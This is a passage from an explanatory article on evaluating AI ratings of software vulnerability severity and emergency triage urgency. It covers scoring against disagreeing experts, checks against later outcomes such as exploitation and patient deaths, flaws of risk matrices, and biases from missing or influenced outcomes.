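A series of public competitions called Learning With Disagreements was set up to change that. Leonardelli and colleagues describe the third, held in 2025 and the first to include ordered scales. In one of its datasets, four people each rated 500 pairs of questions for similarity in meaning, from −5 to 5. For "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?", they gave −1, −3, 5 and 4. The average, 1.25, is more than two points from every rating. Competitors could predict the distribution of the ratings, each person's rating, or both.

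For severity bands, the ranked probability score measures how close a predicted distribution is to the actual one, taking the order of the bands into account. For each boundary between bands, the evaluator subtracts the predicted share of ratings below it from the actual share and squares the difference. The score is the sum of these squares, so a perfect prediction scores 0.

| Boundary | Experts at or below | Prediction: certainly high | Prediction: half low, half critical |
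|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Medium | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| High | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Score | | 0.48 | 0.03 |

An AI that gives the median with certainty scores 0.48, far worse than one that predicts a split between the extremes. The probabilities from the Dawid–Skene example score 0.27. The Dawid–Skene method estimates the one true band, not what five people will say, so this score is not a criticism of it.

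A vague prediction can score well on a disputed flaw. Giving each band 25% scores 0.055 here but 0.375 on a flaw that all five experts rate high, so the evaluator should average the score over disputed and agreed flaws. Small score differences on a single flaw are not meaningful. If all experts were split in the same proportions as these five, a perfect prediction would still score 0.14 on average against random panels of five, because each panel's split would differ a little from the overall one.

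Leonardelli and colleagues used a related measure, the Wasserstein distance, for the ordered scales. It adds up the differences without squaring them and gives 1.2 and 0.3 for the two predictions in the table, which are easy to interpret as the average number of bands by which the ratings would have to move. However, it encourages false certainty when few experts rate each flaw. If 60% of experts would say high and 40% medium, but only one of them rates the flaw, the best strategy under this distance is to predict high with certainty, whereas under the ranked probability score it is to predict 60% high and 40% medium.

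### Whether the spread is only carelessness

Experts may disagree because some of them are tired or badly informed, and an AI that learned to reproduce that disagreement would be learning to predict mistakes. The Scope judgment in CVSS is a bad case of this problem, because Wunder and colleagues' scorers split about 60/40 regardless of the flaw. An AI that always predicted that split would score almost perfectly without distinguishing one flaw from another. Plank acknowledges that separating errors from real variation is an unsolved problem that researchers have largely overlooked.

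Combining the ratings into a single label hides carelessness without removing it, and a majority of careless raters will produce a careless label. Separate ratings at least show which flaws need another look, so they are worth keeping and publishing, but not every spread is a suitable target for an AI. Where a fact was missing or a rule unclear, the evaluator should supply the fact or clarify the rule and collect the ratings again. The distribution becomes a reasonable target only after that, and only if the raters' differences persist when they rate the same flaws a second time.

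Until then, an evaluator can report the AI's results separately for settled and contested cases, as Borgohain and Mariathas suggest. If five informed experts all rate a flaw high and the AI rates it differently, the AI is probably wrong. But if the experts split between low and critical, the AI's rating may simply match some of theirs.

If the evaluator can find out who holds which view, separate reference ratings are better than a distribution. A company can't tell from a distribution of 40% low and 40% critical whether its own servers belong with the first group or the second. Some entrants in the 2025 competition predicted each person's rating from that person's earlier ones and built the distribution from the results. A test of severity ratings could do the same with organisations. The evaluator would tell the AI that the software runs on a public server and expect a rating of critical,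 then tell it that the same software runs on an isolated test machine and expect low.

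## Checking ratings against what later happened

Evaluators can instead check whether the items the AI rated higher later turned out worse. For software flaws, they can check whether attackers exploited them, and for emergency department patients, whether they died or needed intensive care. These outcomes can reveal errors that the AI shares with the experts. Agreement statistics cannot, whether or not evaluators combine the experts' ratings, because they only compare the AI's ratings with expert opinion.

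Suppose an AI and a panel of experts rate the same 100 flaws, and attackers exploit five of them over the next year. The panel and the AI had each marked 20 flaws critical, with ten on both lists. The panel's list included two of the exploited flaws, and the AI's included four.

| | Panel: critical | Panel: not critical |
|---|---|---|
| AI: critical | 10 | 10 |
| AI: not critical | 10 | 70 |

The AI and the panel agree on 80 of the 100 flaws. Chance agreement is 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.375. An evaluator who used the panel as the reference would report a weak result for the AI, although both gave the same number of critical ratings and the AI's included twice as many of the exploited flaws.

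Five exploited flaws are too few to show that the AI is better than the panel. The comparison depends only on the flaws that one caught and the other missed, and there are at most four of those. If the AI and the panel were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen half the time or more. If the AI really catches 80% of exploited flaws and the panel 40%, and their misses are unrelated, a study needs about 25 exploited flaws for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If five in every hundred flaws are exploited, the study would have to rate about 500.

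### Which flaws attackers use

The best-known public record of attacks is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list, kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. It began with 311 flaws in November 2021 and had 1,484 by December 2025, according to UZCERT's *CISA KEV Catalog Expands*.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST publishes daily, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit each software flaw in the next 30 days. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) explains that the EPSS model uses the vendor, the flaw's age, words in its description, its CVSS judgments, mentions online and published attack code. The model does not account for how much damage an attack would do or what protections a particular organisation has. Because EPSS is itself a prediction, an evaluator should use it as a baseline to compare the AI against, not as the outcome.

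Security researchers judge such systems by coverage and efficiency. Coverage, or recall, is the share of exploited flaws that a rule selects. Efficiency, or precision, is the share of selected flaws that attackers exploit. In the example, the AI has 80% coverage and 20% efficiency, compared with 40% and 10% for the panel.

In *Introducing EPSS v4*, Empirical Security, the company that develops EPSS, compares two rules on about 239,000 flaws, counting attacks recorded over the following 30 days.

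| Rule | Share of flaws selected | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7.0 or higher | 50.7% | 74.6% | about 6% |
| EPSS, with a threshold giving similar coverage | 6% | about 75% | 47% |

Choosing half of the flaws at random would have covered about half of the exploited ones. By these figures, attackers were nearly three times as likely to exploit a flaw rated high or critical as one rated lower. The CVSS bands therefore carry some information about exploitation, but only about 6% of the flaws in the top two bands had a recorded attack that month. *Predictive Vulnerability Scoring System* (Roytman and Jacobs, 2019) put the efficiency of the same rule at 5–7%, so it has hardly changed.

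The comparison makes EPSS look slightly better than it should as a standard for an AI that rates newly found flaws. EPSS scores change when somebody publishes attack code, whereas a CVSS base score describes the flaw itself. An AI rating an unpublished flaw also lacks news such as published attack code, so a fair test would compare its rating with the CVSS score. The gap between CVSS and EPSS may also have widened since the comparison, because a fifth version of EPSS replaced the fourth in June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the new version scored 0.633 on the company's accuracy measure, up from 0.514. Random guessing scores about 0.025 on that measure, and a perfect model scores 1.

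Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) ran a stricter test in *Ties at the Top*. They reconstructed each flaw's scores as of 30 days after publication, selected the top 5% by CVSS and the top 5% by EPSS, and counted how many of those flaws CISA added to its list in the next 180 days.

| Flaws published | Number | Later listed | Caught by CVSS | Caught by EPSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to 31 December 2025 | 38,368 | 40 | 5 | 16 |
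| January to March 2026 | 15,141 | 11 | 4 | 3 |

A random 5% would have caught about two of the 40 listed flaws from 2025. EPSS was clearly ahead that year, but the 11 listed flaws from early 2026 are too few to settle the comparison. Even in 2025, 21 of the 40 were on neither list.

The CVSS results also depend heavily on how Martinuz and Ceravolo broke ties. In the 2025 group, flaws with a score of exactly 9.8 filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places, and many more had the same score. They took the earliest published, which caught five. Other choices among the tied flaws would have caught from three to nine. Four severity bands produce even larger ties, so an evaluator who gives the AI and the experts a fixed number of places has to state beforehand how to break ties for the last ones.

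CISA listed nine of the 3,984 flaws in the 2025 group that had CVSS scores of 9.8 or more (0.23%), and 31 of the 34,384 others (0.09%). The higher-scoring flaws were about two and a half times as likely to be listed, but listing was rare in both groups.

The date of the scores matters as well. One flaw published in December 2025 had a CVSS score of 9.9 after a week and 8.8 after a month, because the NVD had by then added its own score. Its EPSS probability rose from 3.5% to 63.8% over the same period, and CISA listed it in March. A CVSS cutoff between those two scores would have caught the flaw after a week but missed it after a month. Dates also matter when testing a language model, because its training data may describe attacks that have already happened. Only attacks that happened after its training data ends can test its foresight.

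### Whether urgent patients do worse

Emergency departments have checked ratings against outcomes for longer. A nurse or doctor rates each arriving patient's urgency on a five-level scale. One widely used scale, the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), runs from 1 for patients who need immediate treatment to 5 for the least urgent. The level depends on the patient's stability and vital signs, and on how many tests and treatments they will probably need.

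Nurses agree fairly well on these levels. In *Nurses’ accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, 69 nurses at four Swiss hospitals rated 30 written cases, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78. For children's triage, *Are Pediatric Triage Systems Reliable in the Emergency Department?* pooled earlier studies and found a weighted kappa of 0.75 between nurses and 0.66 between nurses and experts. Agreement varied widely by scale, from 0.25 for the Australian scale to 0.81 for the Emergency Severity Index.

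van Wegen, Fransen and colleagues (2025), in *The association between urgency level and hospital admission, mortality and resource utilization*, examined 696,518 visits to Dutch emergency departments that used three different scales. They merged the two least urgent levels of each scale. The percentages below come from their counts for the ESI.

| Level | Patients | Admitted or transferred | Died in hospital after admission |
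|---|---|---|---|
| Not urgent | 27,718 | 6.9% | 0.12% |
| Urgent | 147,289 | 33% | 1.0% |
| Very urgent | 37,117 | 67% | 5.2% |
| Most urgent | 2,143 | 84% | 26% |

This is a check of calibration per band, meaning how often the outcome occurred in each band. The risk of death rises at every step, and the table shows by how much, which the names of the bands can't do. (The paper's summary gives a mortality of 0.8% for the lowest ESI level. That figure is the level's share of all deaths, 32 of 4,029.)

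Evaluators often reduce such a table to one number, the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a more urgent level than a randomly chosen patient who survived, with a tie counting as half. It is 0.5 for random ratings and 1 for a perfect ordering. Somers' D considers all pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. It is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, which equals 2 × AUC − 1. Both measures use only the order of the levels, so they suit ordinal ratings.

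The example of 100 flaws has 5 × 95 = 475 pairs of one exploited and one unexploited flaw. The AI puts 4 × 79 = 316 of them in the right order and 1 × 16 = 16 in the wrong order, and the rest are ties. Its Somers' D is (316 − 16) / 475 = 0.63 and its AUC is 0.82. The panel's Somers' D is 0.21 and its AUC is 0.61.

For deaths after admission, the Dutch counts give these results:

| Scale | AUC | Somers' D | Deaths in the lowest band |
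|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Severity Index | 0.75 | 0.51 | 1 in 866 |
| Manchester Triage System | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1 in 268 |
| Netherlands Triage Standard | 0.70 | 0.41 | 1 in 155 |

The ESI and the Manchester system order patients about equally well overall, but patients in the Manchester system's lowest band were three times as likely to die as those in the ESI's. The ESI put only 13% of patients in its lowest band, while the Manchester system put 29% there. For a hospital that lets its lowest band wait for hours, the death rate in that band matters more than the AUC. Van Wegen and colleagues conclude that the ESI separates patients better, based on odds relative to the lowest band, where the ESI is strongest. Only one hospital in the study used the ESI, so some of the difference may come from its patients.

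An AUC, like a rank correlation, stays the same if an AI rates everybody one level too high, as long as no levels merge at the top. Calibration per level reveals that error, because the patients at each level will do better than patients at that level usually do. An evaluator should report both the AUC and the calibration per level.

*Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index* (Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues, 2025) combined 27 studies of 510,777 patients. Most of the studies counted ESI levels 1 and 2 as urgent. The ESI missed 18% of the patients who died soon afterwards and 18% of those who went to intensive care. It also rated as urgent about 30% of the patients who did not die. The paper used death and intensive care as stand-ins for urgency because there is no accepted standard for how urgent a patient really was.

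### AI triage tested both ways

*Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) compared AI ratings with expert opinion and outcomes, using 236 visits to a Hong Kong hospital. Two senior nurses rated each case from the triage notes, and a third settled disagreements. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, rated the same notes twice, once with access to the local triage guidelines and similar past cases and once without. The researchers also determined what happened next to 226 of the patients. They counted 130 as high-severity because the patients had signs of life-threatening illness, needed substantial treatment or were admitted to hospital.

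| Rater | Quadratic kappa with the experts | High-severity patients put in the top three levels | Other patients put in the bottom two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with guidelines and past cases | 0.90 | 124 of 130 | 77 of 96 |
| AI without them | 0.80 | 122 of 130 | 66 of 96 |
| Nurses on duty | – | 117 of 130 | 78 of 96 |

The plain model gave the experts' exact level for only 54% of patients, against 80% for the better-equipped one, yet it caught almost as many high-severity patients. Its disagreements with the experts came mainly from rating patients too high, as the last column also shows. The outcomes confirm that the experts were right to rate many of those patients lower than the model did. They don't show how accurate the experts were, because the bottom row covers the nurses who first saw the patients, not the expert panel. Running the panel's ratings through the same test would show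 whether the AI was right when it disagreed with them.

Wong and Wong also compare the 0.90 with the two senior nurses' kappa with each other, 0.887. The comparison favours the AI because its reference was a settled label, which contains less individual error than one nurse's rating.

The model that agrees best with doctors may not be the best at predicting what happens to patients. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, gave seven models the records of 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital. DeepSeek came closest to the doctors' triage levels, with a quadratic kappa of 0.467, against 0.402 for Claude Sonnet 4. For predicting hospital admission, Claude's kappa was about 0.46 and DeepSeek's about 0.37. But each model predicted admission separately from the triage level, so this doesn't show that Claude's triage levels predicted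 admission better. Admission is also a doctor's decision, so it is partly another opinion.

Outcomes would be particularly useful when human raters disagree. In *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments*, a language model reached a weighted kappa of 0.80 with senior doctors, while the nurses on duty reached 0.08. The senior doctors had reviewed more information than the nurses had at the time. The nurses' kappa is so low that it probably reflects the choice of reference more than their skill.

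### Severity is not likelihood

One objection to testing severity ratings against exploitation is that they don't predict it. A flaw that gives an attacker complete control of a program with twelve users is severe, but probably nobody will ever attack it. Its absence from CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities wouldn't show that rating it "critical" was wrong.

Exploitation is a better test of priority than of severity, though an incomplete one, because it leaves out how much an attack would harm a particular organisation. Different rating systems measure such different things that their lists barely overlap. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) ranked 600 Microsoft flaws by CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and Microsoft's own index, and only five were in the top hundred on all four.

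An evaluator can test severity ratings by considering only the flaws that attackers exploited and checking whether the higher-rated ones did more damage, but few victims publish enough detail for this. Without that detail, the fairer conclusion from a poor result is that people should not use the ratings alone to decide what to fix first, even if the ratings are accurate about severity.

### Matrices that put risks in the wrong order

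Many organisations grade likelihood and severity separately, then look up a risk band in a table called a risk matrix. Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that such a table can put the smaller of two risks in the higher band, even if every likelihood and severity grade is correct.

In a simple example, a risk matrix grades frequency and severity as high or low. Both run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 is high. The matrix rates a risk as high if both grades are high, low if both are low, and medium if they differ. More severe events are rarer in this example, with frequency = 0.75 − severity. The true risk is frequency times severity.

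| Event | Severity | Frequency | Band | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.05 | medium | 0.035 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.35 | low | 0.140 |

Event B is four times as risky as event A but gets the lower band. Under this relationship, every risk rated low is greater than every risk rated medium, because the low risks lie between 0.125 and 0.141 and the medium risks are all below 0.125. Choosing at random which of two risks to treat first would work better than following the matrix.

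*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) gives a more practical example, taken from Cox, which compares a machine that spills one ounce of fuel five times an hour with another that leaks ten pounds once a week. A US military standard would rate the small spills medium and the weekly leak high, even though the small spills add up to more than 52 pounds a week.

Risk matrices don't always misrank real risks. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, placed 12 infections that people can catch from donated blood in a matrix. The severe ones were much rarer, as Cox's argument requires (rank correlation −0.81). The matrix still separated the low risks from the medium ones correctly, although risks within the low band differed as much as a thousandfold. It rated a smaller risk above a larger one only after they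 added invented infections that fitted the same trend. They recommend keeping matrices but not letting them drive decisions.

Cox also worked out a minimum standard for risk matrices, which is that every risk in the top band should be larger than every risk in the bottom band. A top-band cell therefore cannot share an edge with a bottom-band cell, so a matrix needs at least three bands. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the reasoning step by step. An organisation can quickly check whether its own matrix meets this standard.

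If an AI and the experts all follow the same matrix, they would agree perfectly even on an inverted ranking. The evaluator can detect the inversion afterwards by comparing the average loss per item in each band, which will be lower in the medium band than in the low one.

### When the ratings change the outcome

A high rating usually makes people act, and their action can prevent the outcome that would have confirmed the rating. Suppose ten patients will die unless somebody treats them quickly. Nurses rate six of them urgent, and quick treatment saves five of those six. The sixth dies, as do the four patients the nurses didn't rate urgent. An AI whose ratings nobody sees also rates six of the ten urgent, three of whom the nurses rated urgent and three of whom they didn't. The AI therefore rated three or four of the five patients who died urgent, and the nurses rated one. Judged by deaths,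 the AI looks at least three times as good as the nurses, although each recognised six of the ten urgent patients.

The bias can also run the other way. If a doctor admits a patient partly because the nurse rated the patient urgent, the admission seems to confirm that rating. In the Hong Kong study, some patients counted as high-severity because a doctor had admitted or treated them, which may have made the on-duty nurses' ratings look more accurate.

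Evaluators can reduce the influence of the response to a rating by choosing outcomes that depend mostly on the patient's condition, such as dangerously abnormal vital signs or the need for emergency surgery. For software, they can count attack attempts on decoy computers, which happen whether or not real users have installed the fix. But if a maintainer repairs a critical flaw before outsiders learn of it, there may be no attacks to count.

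A randomised trial avoids the bias. Staff would act on the AI's ratings for some patients and on the nurses' for others, and the evaluator would compare how the two groups fared. A 2026 review of 14 studies, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, found no such trial. The studies reported AUCs from 0.64 to 0.99, but none showed that patients did better.

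### When nobody looked, or nothing happened

CISA's list contains only attacks that somebody noticed and reported, and that number depends on who is looking. According to a directory kept by GCVE, which runs a public vulnerability database, the EU agency ENISA lists 56 entries, the Shadowserver Foundation, which runs decoy computers around the world, lists 1,307, and a company called Previdian lists 2,803. Empirical Security records attacks on about 12,000 flaws every month. A flaw's absence from one list is therefore weak evidence that nobody attacked it.

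Missing outcomes distort the results most when the rating affects which ones are missing. If investigators look hardest at flaws rated critical, they will find more attacks on those flaws, and the ratings will seem more predictive than they are. Decoy computers help because they record the attacks that reach them, whatever rating the flaw has. An evaluator can also repeat the analysis with several lists of exploited flaws and see whether the AI still beats the panel.

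Missing patients can also affect the result. Wong and Wong left out ten people who went home before a doctor saw them. The AI led the nurses by seven patients, so in the most extreme case those ten could have reversed its lead. That is unlikely, but studies should calculate and publish this worst case.

The most serious outcomes may never occur in the sample. If none of 300 flaws rated critical led to a catastrophe, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Vatanpour and colleagues chose blood transfusions for their test partly because disease outbreaks from drinking water are too rare in rich countries to provide data. Waiting longer helps little if the software, the attackers and the AI have all changed by the time the outcomes occur.

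### Tests that don't need outcomes

One substitute for real outcomes is a set of planted cases, which the evaluator writes so that the right answer is known. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 50 such cases, including plain emergencies, borderline cases and cases with misleading details. Invented cases tend to be tidier than real ones, and the answer assigned to a borderline case is still the writer's opinion.

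Testing the AI on pairs of cases that differ in one fact is more reliable. An evaluator can take a report of a flaw that attackers can exploit without any action by the victim, then change it so that the victim must first open a file. In the earlier CVSS example, that change alone lowered the score from 9.8 to 8.8, so an AI that gives both versions the same score has not accounted for it.

For software, the strongest substitute is to carry out the attack on a test installation. The tester records what access the attack needed and what it read, changed or stopped, then uses those observations to make the CVSS judgments. The two analysts who did this for the runC flaw found an access requirement that all four published scores had missed. Random sampling matters here too, because a tester who picks the flaws that look easiest to exploit will mostly confirm high ratings.

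The result of trying an attack depends on the configuration. Testing the Temporal flaw could show whether one customer can delete another's workflows on a standard installation and how hard the workflow IDs are to guess, but not how much the deletion would matter to the victim. A failed attack is also weaker evidence than a successful one, since a more skilled attacker might succeed.

When nobody can run the attack, the evaluator can still check the raters' reasons. A reason usually contains a factual claim, such as "the attacker needs an administrator's password" or "the service restarts by itself", that someone can check in the code or the documentation. For the Temporal flaw, the public record was enough to refute Help Net Security's claim about the credential an attacker needs. A rating based on a false claim loses its support even if every expert made the same mistake. The check works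 equally well on the AI's reasons, if the checker doesn't know whose reasons they are.
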